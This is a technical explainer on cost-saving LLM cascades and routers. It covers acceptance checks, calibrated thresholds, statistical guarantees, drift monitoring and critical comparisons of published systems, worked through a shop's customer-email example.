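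The main weakness of self-checking is that a model tends to miss its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as checkers on medical questions about images. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the model had written the answer itself. A checker that accepted 30% of other models' wrong answers would then accept about 50% to 78% of its own. Using a different small model as the checker should therefore help, and it costs no more. Training also helps. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to check their own solutions also became better at checking other models' solutions.

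A related check asks the model whether its answer is true or false and uses the probability it gives to "true". Chuang and colleagues found that this worked well for Phi-3.5-mini on arithmetic problems but failed on commonsense questions.

### Reading the model's internal signals

While a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small predictor that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model will answer correctly. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from the model's graded answers to past questions. Because the probe can run before the model writes anything, it works as a router.

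Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained such probes on mathematics and programming questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 84% of the time, compared with 61% for a predictor that used only question length.

The probes were then used to choose among five options on competition mathematics problems: two smaller models and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The system matched high effort's 92.0% accuracy at about 70% less cost, but medium effort alone reached 91.4% at about the same cost, so the probes added roughly half a point of accuracy. A simpler cascade between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort matched medium effort's accuracy at 17% less cost, which is a fairer estimate of the savings.

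Probes get worse as models reason for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, they ranked 78% of pairs correctly at low effort but 64% at high effort, probably because more of the outcome depends on reasoning that hasn't happened yet. Probes can also fail on new kinds of question. A probe trained on competition problems for a DeepSeek model ranked 74% of pairs correctly on similar problems but only 51.5% on school arithmetic, barely better than guessing. Training on more varied questions may help. Chuang and colleagues trained probes on 13 sets of questions and tested them on a fourteenth, and these still ranked among their best three checks. A probe needs access to the model's internals, so it works only for models that a team runs itself.

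### Running a test on the output

Software can check some outputs directly. It can run a program against a set of tests, or check that an extracted invoice has every field and that its lines add up to the total. For the lamp email, the shop can calculate the days since purchase from the order record and reject any draft that promises a refund after day 30. These checks don't use a confidence score, so the model's overconfidence doesn't affect them.

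Even with good tests, a weak model can't save much money. Lugoloobi and colleagues had models write five programs for each task in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and counted a task as solved if at least one program passed the benchmark's tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 15% of the tasks, so a cascade that kept its first passing program would escalate the other 85%. If all programs are equally long, five drafts cost about 6% of a large-model answer at a price ratio of 80, so the cascade would save about 9%. At a ratio of 4, the drafts cost more than the large model's answer.

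Real tests are usually less thorough than a benchmark's, and repeated attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass. Suppose each wrong program has a 5% chance of passing. If the model writes five independent programs for a task it can't solve, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The same experiment found that a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters solved 30% of the tasks. If it made five attempts at each of the other 70%, these tests would accept a wrong program on about 16% of all tasks, so at best 65% of the accepted programs would be right. The independence assumption is rough, but retries still raise the risk, so a team that lets the small model retry until it passes needs stricter tests than one that allows a single attempt.

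Few requests come with tests. The small model can write them, but if it has misread the task, its tests are likely to repeat the mistake. Tests from the customer, the existing software or a different model are safer.

### What each check needs

| Check | Graded examples | Access to the model | Extra calls | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained grader | Many, similar to live requests | Text only | None, apart from a tiny grading model | High-volume tasks with few possible answers |
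| Token probabilities | Some, to choose a rule and a threshold | Token probabilities | None | Labels and extracted data, mostly from open models |
| Stated confidence | Some, to check the spread and choose a threshold | Text only | None | Yes-or-no judgments by recent small models |
| Self-checking | About 50 | Text only | At least one small-model call | Answers that a supplied document can confirm, when the price ratio is large |
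| Activation probe | Many, of the same kind as live requests | Internal activations | None | Models the team runs itself, with short reasoning |
| Executable test | None, but someone must write the tests | Text only | None, apart from retries | Code, calculations and structured data |

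## Setting the threshold and keeping it valid

The threshold determines how many of the small model's answers a cascade keeps. Suppose the shop runs an acceptance check on its 1,000 graded emails, keeps the small model's answers to 700 of them and sends the other 300 to the larger model.

| | Both right | Only small right | Only large right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept (700)** | 610 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
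| **Escalated (300)** | 120 | 20 | 120 | 40 |

The cascade is right on 640 of the kept emails and 240 of the escalated ones. That makes 880, as many as the large model gets right alone, with 70% fewer large-model calls. The small model's 60 mistakes on the kept emails don't lower the total, because the large model would also get 30 of those emails wrong, and the other 30 are offset by 30 emails that only the small model gets right.

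### What a looser threshold does

The rows group the emails by their score on the check, from highest to lowest. In each row, the last two columns describe a cascade that keeps that group and every group above it.

| Emails by score | Small model right | Large model right | Cascade right | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 485 | 476 | 889 | 50% |
| Next 100 | 86 | 86 | 889 | 40% |
| Next 100 | 69 | 78 | 880 | 30% |
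| Next 100 | 60 | 82 | 858 | 20% |
| Next 100 | 48 | 80 | 826 | 10% |
| Last 100 | 32 | 78 | 780 | 0% |

Loosening the threshold to keep 800 answers saves another 100 large-model calls and loses 22 right answers. Saving the next 100 calls loses 32 more right answers, and saving the last 100 loses another 46.

The table also shows that the shop's present threshold matches the large model's total only because gains in the top group offset a loss of 9 correct answers in the third. The accuracy of the kept answers is a poor guide to setting the threshold. With 800 kept, 87.5% of them are right, close to the large model's 88%, but the cascade as a whole gets 22 fewer answers right than the large model would alone.

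### Where the threshold should be

By the time the check runs, the shop has already paid for the small model's answer, so only the cost of the large model matters. Let p be the small model's chance of being right on an email, a the large model's chance, c the price of a large-model reply, and V what one more right answer is worth to the shop. Escalating gains (a − p)V on average and costs c. The shop should therefore keep the small model's answer when

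p ≥ a − c/V

If the score is calibrated, it can serve as p. With GPT-6.2 Astra at 4.8 cents a reply and a right answer worth 40 cents, c/V is 0.12, so the shop should escalate only where the large model leads by more than 12 points. It should keep the small model's answers for the third group in the table, where the lead is 9 points, and escalate the fourth, where the lead is 22. The present threshold is the best of those in the table if a right answer is worth between about 22 and 53 cents. If a right answer is worth a dollar, the shop should keep only 600 of the small model's answers.

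Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, derive the same rule but replace *a* with the large model's average accuracy. The shop then needs only one number about the large model, but the rule assumes that the model is equally accurate on kept and escalated requests. The shop's large model is right on 91% of the kept emails and 80% of the escalated ones, because emails that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

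If a right answer is worth 40 cents, the simplified rule gives a threshold of 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, so the cascade escalates the third group. This costs $4.80 and adds 9 right answers, worth $3.60.

Kotte also assumes that the large model's accuracy does not vary with the score when proving that a threshold on a calibrated score gives the cheapest cascade for a target accuracy, and calls this the most restrictive assumption in the proof. It nearly held in Kotte's photo-search test, where the large model scored 0.928 on the escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries. That test covers one narrow task. Teams can check the assumption on their own task by grading the large model's answers in each score group.

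When the assumption fails, one threshold may still be enough, provided the large model's lead grows as the score falls. The table shows this pattern, but it would not hold if many low-scoring emails were the unanswerable delivery-date questions, on which the large model has little lead.

### What poor calibration costs

Zhang and colleagues also limit the damage a badly calibrated score can do. They define the loss on a request as the chance of a wrong answer plus a weighted penalty for calling the large model. They compare the threshold with an ideal rule based on the small model's true accuracy at every score.

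Routing by the score and routing by the true accuracy give different decisions only when the two values fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.76, and the small model is right 70% of the time when its score is 0.80. Keeping those answers loses an average of 0.06 per answer, which is less than the 0.10 gap between the score and the true accuracy. Because the threshold always lies between the two values when the decisions differ, the average loss from miscalibration cannot exceed the average calibration error.

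After Kotte repaired his scores, their average error was 0.03, which limits the loss to 3 wrong answers per 100 requests or the equivalent in cost. The overconfident scores in the shop's earlier calibration example had an error of 0.168, which raises the limit to 16.8 wrong answers per 100 requests. That limit is no help because it is larger than the 10-point gap between the two models.

This result again assumes constant large-model accuracy. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption and add a second term, the average distance between the large model's real accuracy at each score and the single figure used in the rule. For the shop, this term alone is 7.2 points. The bound holds but is well above the actual loss, which is zero if the shop ignores cost, because a threshold of 0.88 keeps the top 500 emails and reaches 889, the best total in the table.

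Kotte shows that the calibration error of isotonic regression falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of graded examples. If it falls no faster than that, halving the error takes eight times as many examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested their rule on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. The cascade averaged 70.4% accuracy, against 69.1% for the large model alone, and skipped 47% of the large-model calls. The saving was only about 16% when calls were weighted by model size, because the small model was a third as big as the large one. Part of the accuracy gain came from combining the two models' answers on escalated questions, which a plain cascade doesn't do.

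### Guarantees from a graded sample

The counts in the table come from one sample, and the counts for the next thousand emails will differ. A statistical guarantee is a limit, such as "at most 10% of kept answers are wrong", that is calculated from a sample and holds with a stated probability.

The simplest case is a sample with no errors. If 1% of kept answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the shop grades 300 answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At the same confidence level, finding no errors in n answers puts the rate below about 3/n, so 30 correct answers only show that it is below about 10%.

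Of the shop's 700 kept answers, 60 are wrong. That is an observed error rate of 8.6%, with a 95% upper limit of about 10.5%. The same 60 errors are only 6% of all 1,000 emails, so it matters whether a guarantee covers the kept answers or all requests.

This calculation is valid for a threshold that the shop chose before looking at the sample. It isn't valid if the shop tries many thresholds on the same sample and picks the loosest one that passes. Suppose it tries 20 thresholds that are all too loose, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The real tests use the same emails, so the true figure is lower. But *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) shows that the general upper limit is the number of thresholds times the chance of a lucky pass. Here that is 20 × 5%, or 100%, which is no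 limit at all.

One fix is to make each test stricter, allowing a 0.25% chance of a lucky pass instead of 5%. The shop would then need 57 graded answers with no mistakes, instead of 29, to show that a threshold's error rate is below 10%.

Zeighami and colleagues avoid the penalty in their method, BARGAIN, by testing thresholds from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first failure. The method can choose a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold it tests wrongly passes, so the overall risk is that of one wrong pass, however many thresholds are on the list. But an unlucky early failure can stop the search before it reaches a looser threshold that would have been fine.

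BARGAIN also saves labels by sampling only records that score above the threshold under test, and by stopping once the threshold passes or more labels no longer seem worthwhile. Its test accounts for how much the results vary, unlike Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative. With 50 labels and a 10% risk of failure, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of 15 points, so a threshold with a 90% target would fail even if all 50 answers matched.

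The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the small model and GPT-4o as the large one on four yes-or-no tasks with about 1,000 documents each. They aimed to match GPT-4o on at least 90% of documents, with a 10% risk of missing that target. The table gives the share of GPT-4o calls each method avoided, after counting the calls used for labelling.

| Task | SUPG, an earlier method | BARGAIN, one threshold | BARGAIN, separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" |
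|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 3% | 42% | 37% |
| Court opinions | 24% | 48% | 59% |
| Film scripts | 2% | 0% | 11% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 4% | 48% | 43% |

BARGAIN is clearly better than SUPG on three of the four tasks, but its savings vary widely, from 0% to 59%. The often-quoted "up to 86%" is a relative improvement over SUPG. The average share of calls avoided across the paper's eight data sets rose from about 35% with SUPG to 65% with BARGAIN, and the four data sets with the largest shares used older models that were not language models.

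SUPG's guarantee relies on an approximation that holds only for large samples. After 100 labels in an image data set were changed, SUPG missed its target in more than 75% of runs, although its guarantee allowed at most 10%.

hamel.dev's *Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade* gives a practitioner's version of BARGAIN. A team labels about 500 records with the large model, tests every observed confidence value as a threshold, and picks the cheapest one that meets the target. Taken literally, that is the procedure that breaks the guarantee, so the ordered test shouldn't be left out. On a batch of only 1,000 records, 500 labels would also use up half of the possible saving.

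### Certifying two thresholds at once

A cascade with more stages has more thresholds to choose. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) first shows a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a short extract from each document. If the score is too low, the model gets the whole document, and if the score is still too low, the document goes to GPT-5.5. The thresholds for the first two stages have to be chosen together, because loosening the first changes which documents reach the second.

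The method allows up to 32 values for the first threshold and 64 for the second, or up to 2,048 pairs. For each first threshold, it tests the second from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure, as BARGAIN does. It therefore splits its 5% risk of failure 32 ways instead of 2,048. It then picks the cheapest pair that passes, which needs no further labels because the cost depends only on how many documents reach each stage and how long they are. On the smaller data sets, a pair needs at least 119 labels with no mistakes to pass at a target of 90% agreement with GPT-5.5.

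On average across 13 tasks, 14.6% of documents went to GPT-5.5, ranging from 2.5% on the easiest task to 31.2% on the hardest. To check the guarantee, the researchers drew 20 new samples for each task. Nine of the 260 runs missed the target, which is within the 5% the guarantee allows. But six of the nine were on a single task, deciding whether a dialogue ended in a cancellation. If the guarantee held, six or more misses in 20 runs of a given task would happen only about once in 3,000 times, so those runs probably didn't meet some condition of the proof. The researchers say that the miss counts and costs still need checking, so the savings are best treated as provisional.

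### Matching the large model and being right

BARGAIN and CascadeFilter both guarantee agreement with the large model, which Hamel Husain stresses on hamel.dev is different from agreement with people's labels. He and his colleagues show that the cascade's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement minus the large model's error rate. If the shop guaranteed 90% agreement with a large model that is wrong 12% of the time, it could be sure of only 78% right answers, which its small model already achieves alone.

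The formula gives the worst case, in which every disagreement replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The shop's cascade agrees with the large model on 910 to 940 emails, depending on how many mistakes they share. In thirty of the disagreements, only the small model was right, but these count as failures under an agreement target.

To guarantee a limit on the error rate, the shop needs people's grades instead of the large model's labels. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method by Jung and colleagues, which lowers the threshold step by step and calculates an upper limit on the error rate of the small model's kept answers at each step. This limit doesn't cover the whole cascade, since the shop's large model is also wrong on 60 of the 300 emails it receives.

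Any such guarantee sets both an allowed error rate and an allowed chance of exceeding it. In one test on questions about NASA's history, Wu and colleagues allowed a 20% error rate and a 70% chance of exceeding it, so the guarantee had to hold only 30% of the time. Their results imply that about 25% of the kept answers were wrong. With the usual 5% or 10% chance, the same method would have set a stricter threshold and sent more questions to the larger model.

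### Checking the cascade after launch

A guarantee applies only to requests like those in the sample. In *RouteNLP*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured what happens when requests change. They set thresholds so that the system would keep a substandard answer on at most 5% of requests. When they used 500 examples per task to set the thresholds, the measured rate was 4.2%, with an interval of 2.5% to 6.6%, so it was already uncertain whether the system met the target.

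When the requests became harder, quality held up at 96.3% of the largest model's, but the cost rose by about a third because the system escalated more of them. That increase would appear on the bill. When the requests came from a different field, the share of kept answers that were substandard rose to 8.1%, which could go unnoticed because the system's confidence in those answers was high.

The shop can catch the second kind by also sending a random share of its kept emails to the large model. It doesn't need to do this for escalated emails, since both models have already answered those. The share has to be random because a sample of only low-scoring answers would miss mistakes that scored high.

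Suppose the shop receives 1,000 emails a day and audits 2% of the 700 it doesn't escalate. The 14 extra large-model replies cost 67 cents a day, compared with $14.40 for the escalated emails. The shop could measure the gap between the models on the unescalated emails to within about 6 points after a week and about 3 after a month. As with the original sample, people need to grade only the pairs that differ and a few that match.

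A longer period gives a more precise estimate but mixes in data from before any recent change. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, analyze this trade-off for routers. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of audits in the period, while the error from stale data grows with the length of the period and the speed of change. A higher audit rate therefore allows a shorter period. In a simulation with 4,800 requests and two model updates, a router that regularly relearned from the latest 700 requests achieved 97% to 98% of the benefit of one that always had the true values. It also did better after the updates than a router that learned only once. But the data were synthetic, and the simulation audited at least 28% of requests, far more than most services would pay for.

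Monitoring the escalation rate requires no grading. With a true rate of 30% and 1,000 emails a day, the daily rate should stay between about 27% and 33% on 95% of days. A lasting rise suggests harder emails or a less confident small model. A fall lowers costs, but it may mean that an update has made the small model overconfident.

Some changes do not affect the escalation rate. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports on streams of decisions in which the mix of correct answers changed but the inputs and the model's confidence looked the same. Every monitor based on inputs or confidence missed the change. A chi-squared test on the model's own answers detected 95% to 99% of the cases.

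The shop could run this test every week. Suppose 50% of its replies normally offer store credit, 30% a refund and 20% neither. One week, the counts in 1,000 replies are 430, 380 and 190 instead of the expected 500, 300 and 200. The test squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds the results, which gives 31.6. Chance alone produces a value above 6 only 5% of the time, so something has changed. It may be only a seasonal rise in refunds, but if the small model is worse at refunds, the old threshold now lets through more mistakes.

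An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in one subgroup. If 70 of the 700 kept emails came from business customers and 20 of those answers were wrong, the error rate would be 29% for them and 6% for everyone else. *SHIFT-JEV* cites earlier findings that guarantees have to hold for each group separately. That takes many labels, because if an audit of 20 emails from one group finds no errors, the group's error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

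### When to recalibrate

The shop should recheck its threshold whenever the model, the prompt or the acceptance check changes. Changes to the check are easy to miss when the check is itself a language model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) measured how updates changed grading models' scores. One update made the scores stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, and another made them more lenient by 0.42. If the shop's scores followed a bell curve, the share of answers it keeps at the same threshold would go from 70% to 83% after the lenient update, or to 53% after the stricter one.

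Refitting the scores on a fixed set of reference items raised one Qwen judge's F1 from 0.777 to 0.833. A Gemma judge needed almost no correction because the shift had not moved its scores across the cut-off. It therefore makes sense to test after an update whether recalibration is needed.

A fixed test set can detect changes in the system because the requests stay the same, so any change in results beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the system. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning the set whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or output settings change, and going back to the old version if reliability drops. The random audits are still needed to detect changes in the customers, which a fixed set can't show. To handle such changes, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) has teams grade a small sample from each new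 period, keep the old calibration if it still fits, and refit it if not.

Refitting itself takes little computation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests it took 12 seconds, compared with 156 to 4,891 seconds for training various routers, not counting the time to run the models. Guo and colleagues recalibrate whenever they retrain their small models and router. They also recommend monitoring the live system, because they consider thresholds set on a sample only a starting point.

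### Learning from the large model's answers

An ordinary cascade discards the large model's work after each query, so if forty customers ask about the same unusual return, it may send all forty questions to the large model. Wu and colleagues designed Inter-Cascade to reuse that work.

1. When the large model answers an escalated question with enough confidence, it also writes a "strategy", which contains the question, the answer and general advice for similar problems.
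2. The system stores the strategy.
3. For each new question, it finds the two stored questions with the most similar embeddings and adds their strategies to the small model's prompt.
4. The small model answers, and the usual threshold decides whether to keep the answer.

The method doesn't change the small model's parameters, so it also works with models that a company can only use through an API. Wu and colleagues tested it with GPT-3.5-turbo as the small model and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the large one, both old by late 2026.

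| Test | Large-model calls, without and with strategies | Cascade accuracy, without and with strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic (variants of school mathematics problems) | 59.4%, 30.8% | 66.0%, 70.4% |
| NASA-History (factual questions) | 26.7%, 22.5% | 71.9%, 72.6% |

The gain is much larger when questions repeat a pattern. The small model's accuracy rose from 15% to 48% on the mathematics problems but barely changed on the NASA questions, where the cascade remained 6 points below the large model's 78.8%. The general advice seems essential, since GPT-3.5-turbo got only 28% of the NASA questions right when the system added just similar questions and their answers, compared with 67% with full strategies.

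The reported savings of 16% to 52% are probably too high. They almost exactly match the drop in large-model tokens, even though the small model used 128% to 148% more tokens, so the calculation seems to leave out most of the small model's cost. If input and output tokens cost the same within each model, and both models used the same number of tokens per answer before the strategies were added, the method would cut costs on GSM-Symbolic by about 44% when a large-model token costs 80 times as much as a small-model token. It would raise costs by about 10% when the large-model token costs only 4 times as much. If most of the small model's extra tokens are input, which costs less than output, that increase would be smaller or could even become a saving.

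Stored strategies also go out of date, just as a trained grader does. If the shop changed its return policy, it would have to delete the affected strategies. It would also have to recheck the threshold as the collection grows, because each new strategy can change the small model's prompt and therefore its scores.

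## Choosing the model before it runs, and how routers compare with cascades

A router chooses a model from the request alone, so its success depends on how accurately it can predict which model will answer well.

### Predicting the quality gap

Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) trained an early router of this kind in *Hybrid LLM*. They ran a small and a large model on the same requests and scored every answer with BARTScore, an automatic measure of text quality. The router, a language model with only 300 million parameters, reads a request and estimates the chance that the small model's answer will score at least as high as the large model's. If the estimate is above a threshold, the request goes to the small model.

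The router is trained on requests labeled 1 if the small model's answer scored at least as well as the large model's, and 0 otherwise. A label based on one pair of answers is noisy, so the researchers also drew ten answers from each model and used the share of comparisons in which the small model did at least as well. These labels still gave the router little to learn from when the large model was much stronger. With FLAN-T5 (800 million parameters) as the small model and Llama 2 (13 billion) as the large one, the label was 0 for almost 90% of requests. The researchers then counted the small model's answer as good enough if it scored within a margin of the large model's, and chose the margin that made the labels differ most between requests.

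The table gives the results for routers trained with the margin.

| Small and large model | Quality lost with 20% of requests on the small model | With 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| FLAN-T5 800M, Llama 2 13B | 4.7% | 10.3% |

The paper's main claim, up to 40% fewer large-model calls with no loss of quality, comes from the first pair of models. Those two were so close that sending 96% of requests to the smaller one lowered quality by only 1.4%. Sending it a random 40% would probably have lowered quality by about 0.6%, so the router improved on random choice by roughly half a percentage point. When the researchers set thresholds on 500 examples to keep the loss below 1%, the router sent the small model only 16% of requests in the second pair and 5% in the third. Routing avoided the fewest large-model calls where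 the two models differed most. BARTScore is also only a rough measure of quality, since its correlation with GPT-4's grades was 0.26 to 0.46, depending on the pair.

### Learning from people's votes

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers on about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The routers estimate the probability that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's, and call the strong model if the probability reaches a threshold. The votes covered 64 models, so the average pair accounted for less than 0.1% of them. To get enough examples, the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers by their Arena scores, then treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak.

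They built routers in four ways and tested them with GPT-4 as the strong model and the open model Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. The table shows how many requests had to go to GPT-4 to close half of the quality gap between the two models. It gives only the best router's result in each case, which makes the method look slightly better than it is because the best router was picked using the test results.

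| Test | Random routing | Trained on votes | Trained on votes and added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (open-ended questions) | 49% | 25% | 13% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50% | 54% | 34% |

Routers trained only on votes were nearly useless outside the kind of conversation people have on Chatbot Arena. For MMLU, the added training data were about 1,500 graded questions from the same test, less than 2% of the training set. For the other two tests, GPT-4 compared about 120,000 pairs of answers, which cost around $700. A shop could not expect a router trained on public chats to route its emails well, but adding a modest number of its own graded emails to the training data might be enough to fix that.

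On MT Bench, closing half of the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 gave a score of 8.8, which Ong and colleagues describe as 95% of GPT-4's 9.3. Mixtral alone must then have scored about 8.3, or 89% of GPT-4's score. The reported cost saving of 3.66 times is relative to random routing at the same quality. At the paper's prices, routing would cost about a seventh as much as using GPT-4 alone, but would lose half of GPT-4's advantage over Mixtral.

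The routers also worked with models they had not seen in training. Without retraining, the best ones closed 80% of the performance gap between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus by sending 36% of requests to Opus, compared with 72% for random routing. To close the same share of the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, they sent 29% of requests to the larger model, compared with 76% for random routing. The routers seem to have learned something about which questions are hard for weaker models in general, although these results come from MT Bench, which has only 160 questions.

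### One rule for routers and cascades

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, treat both systems as the same choice made with different information. The router estimates each model's quality q and cost c on a request, and picks the model with the highest value of

q − λc

λ sets how heavily cost counts in the choice of model. A higher λ favours cheaper models, and a team can find the value that fits its budget by testing several on a sample of requests.

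If a right answer is again worth 40 cents to the shop, a 1.2-cent reply from GPT-6.2 Sol costs 0.03 of that value, and a 4.8-cent reply from GPT-6.2 Astra costs 0.12. The rule subtracts these fractions from each model's chance of being right. If the router estimates that Sol has a 90% chance of answering the lamp email correctly and Astra 94%, the results are 0.87 for Sol and 0.82 for Astra, so Sol gets the email. If the chances for an email about three overlapping orders are 55% for Sol and 85% for Astra, the results are 0.52 and 0.73, so Astra gets it.

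If this rule spends exactly the budget, no other rule within the budget can have higher average quality. This rule picks the model with the largest q − λc on every request, so no other rule can have a higher average of q − λc. Another rule could therefore achieve higher average quality only by spending more. When two models tie, choosing between them at random lets the system spend exactly the budget.

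A cascade repeats this choice after each answer. Once the shop has paid for Sol's reply, only Astra's cost counts, so Astra has to lead by more than 12 points, compared with 9 for a router. But seeing Sol's draft lets the shop better estimate each model's chance of being right. If the draft looks confused, Sol's chance might fall from 90% to 50% while Astra's stays near 90%, which makes escalation clearly worthwhile.

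With more than two models, Dekoninck and colleagues compare stopping with every possible longer run, not just with calling the next model. If the middle model is weak on a request that the largest one handles well, a rule that looked only one model ahead would stop too early. They also propose *cascade routing*, which can start with any model and skip others. Their proof that the cascade is optimal assumes the estimates at each step are fixed and ignores what the next answer will reveal, so a system that planned for that information might do better.

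### When a plain threshold is enough

Dekoninck and colleagues prove that a plain threshold on the small model's score is equivalent to their rule only if the same decisions could come from estimates that meet these conditions:

- The remaining models cost the same on every request.
- The remaining models have the same expected quality on every request.
- Running several models gives the quality of the last one.

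The conditions apply to the decisions, so the large model's real accuracy may vary as long as the score puts requests in the right order. A threshold fails when two requests have the same score but need different decisions, as with the earlier emails about an unlisted delivery date and about counting days. It also fails when one email has a long attachment that is expensive for the large model to read.

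### When the small model's answer is worth buying

Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that a cascade helps only when judging an answer gives much more information than judging the question. Otherwise, it's better to send each request straight to the most suitable model.

They tested this on tasks that differed in what was easy to judge. The table gives quality in per cent, averaged over a range of budgets. The first column of scores comes from mixing single models at random to fit each budget.

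| Task | What was easy to judge | Random mix | Router | Threshold cascade | Their cascade | Cascade routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to real software, 5 models | The answer | 38.6 | 39.4 | 45.9 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| Mathematics and programming, Qwen models | The question | 45.2 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 58.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions, Llama models | Neither | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

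The first two rows are close to ideal cases. For the software repairs, the cascades could see whether each answer passed the official tests, which also decided the final score. For mathematics and programming, the router knew which benchmark each question came from, and the Qwen models included specialists in each subject. The last row is more like ordinary use, with confidence estimated from token probabilities, and the choice of method hardly mattered there.

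How much better the check needs to be depends on the price ratio. Suppose a router and a cascade both send 300 of the shop's 1,000 emails to the large model. The cascade also pays for 300 discarded drafts, which cost $3.60 with Sol. If each right answer is worth 40 cents, the cascade must get nine more right than the router to recover that. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the discarded drafts cost 18 cents, so one extra right answer covers them. A slightly better check is therefore enough when the small model is 80 times cheaper than the large one, but not when it is 4 times cheaper.

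### The Brick comparison

*Brick* (Massa and Cristofanilli, May 2026) compared several older systems on 5,504 questions covering programming, mathematics, factual knowledge, writing, following instructions and planning. The systems chose among three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the mid-priced DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the most expensive, Kimi 2.6. The paper also introduces its own router, also called Brick, available on the Regolo.ai platform. The router uses two small classifiers to estimate which abilities a question needs and how hard it is. It compares these estimates with each model's success rates, adds a penalty for cost, and picks the model with the lowest total.

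| System | Right answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 63.17% | $0.0014 |
| DeepSeek alone | 73.69% | $0.0029 |
| Kimi alone | 75.02% | $0.0307 |
| FrugalGPT-style cascade | 69.42% | $0.0041 |
| Cascade Routing | 73.40% | $0.0061 |
| RouteLLM | 75.02% | $0.0307 |
| Brick, low-cost setting | 71.62% | $0.0036 |
| Brick, neutral setting | 74.11% | $0.0065 |
| Brick, highest-quality setting | 76.98% | $0.0221 |

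DeepSeek alone was cheaper and more accurate than either cascade or Brick's low-cost setting. Brick's neutral setting scored 0.42 points higher than DeepSeek but cost more than twice as much, or about 86 cents per extra correct answer. Brick looks better at the expensive end, where its highest-quality setting scored almost 2 points higher than Kimi and cost 28% less.

The comparison is unfair to the older systems. Massa and Cristofanilli ran them as published, without fitting them to the new questions, but tuned Brick's settings on those same questions. FrugalGPT's grader, which had no training examples from these questions, accepted a third of Qwen's answers. RouteLLM uses a threshold to control how many questions go to the strong model. It sent essentially every question to Kimi, probably because nobody had adjusted the threshold for these models.

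It is also unclear whether the system called Cascade Routing tests the method of Dekoninck and colleagues, because the paper cites a different team for it. The version tested scores all three models at once, and its cost includes only the model it picks, which makes it closer to a router. The paper estimates that running the models in turn would raise the cost to about $0.0087.

DeepSeek scores well partly because the test counts refusals as wrong answers. On factual questions, Kimi declined to answer 52% of the time, compared with 8% for DeepSeek. A shop that prefers "I don't know" to an invented refund would rank the models differently.

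### Paying for rejected answers at every step

Massa and Cristofanilli argue that cascades are especially wasteful in agents, which may call a model many times for one task. A cascade starts again with the cheapest model at each call, so rejected answers add to the bill each time. In their test, rejected answers added 47% to the cost of the accepted answers in a FrugalGPT-style cascade, and 43% in a Cascade Routing system that runs its models in turn. Each rejection also adds a delay. They say no threshold removes this overhead.

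The extra cost grows in proportion to the rest of the bill, so it is still 47% after ten calls. It is this high because Qwen costs almost half as much per question as DeepSeek, which answered most of the escalated questions. If Qwen's rejected answers had gone straight to Kimi, each would have added only about 5% to the cost of Kimi's answer.

The paper's own table of total bills does not show the cascades losing money. For a task with ten calls, it gives these costs:

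| System | Ten calls |
|---|---|
| FrugalGPT-style cascade | $0.041 |
| Cascade Routing | $0.061 |
| Brick, highest-quality setting | $0.221 |
| Kimi alone | $0.307 |

Cascades cost the least in the table because they mostly use the cheaper models. Massa and Cristofanilli acknowledge that the FrugalGPT-style cascade is cheaper and correctly reply that it is less accurate, but a fair test of their argument would compare systems at equal accuracy. Brick's low-cost setting, which they leave out of this table, would cost about $0.036 for ten calls and was more accurate than the FrugalGPT-style cascade, so it supports their case better than the setting they chose. DeepSeek alone would cost $0.029 and was more accurate than both.

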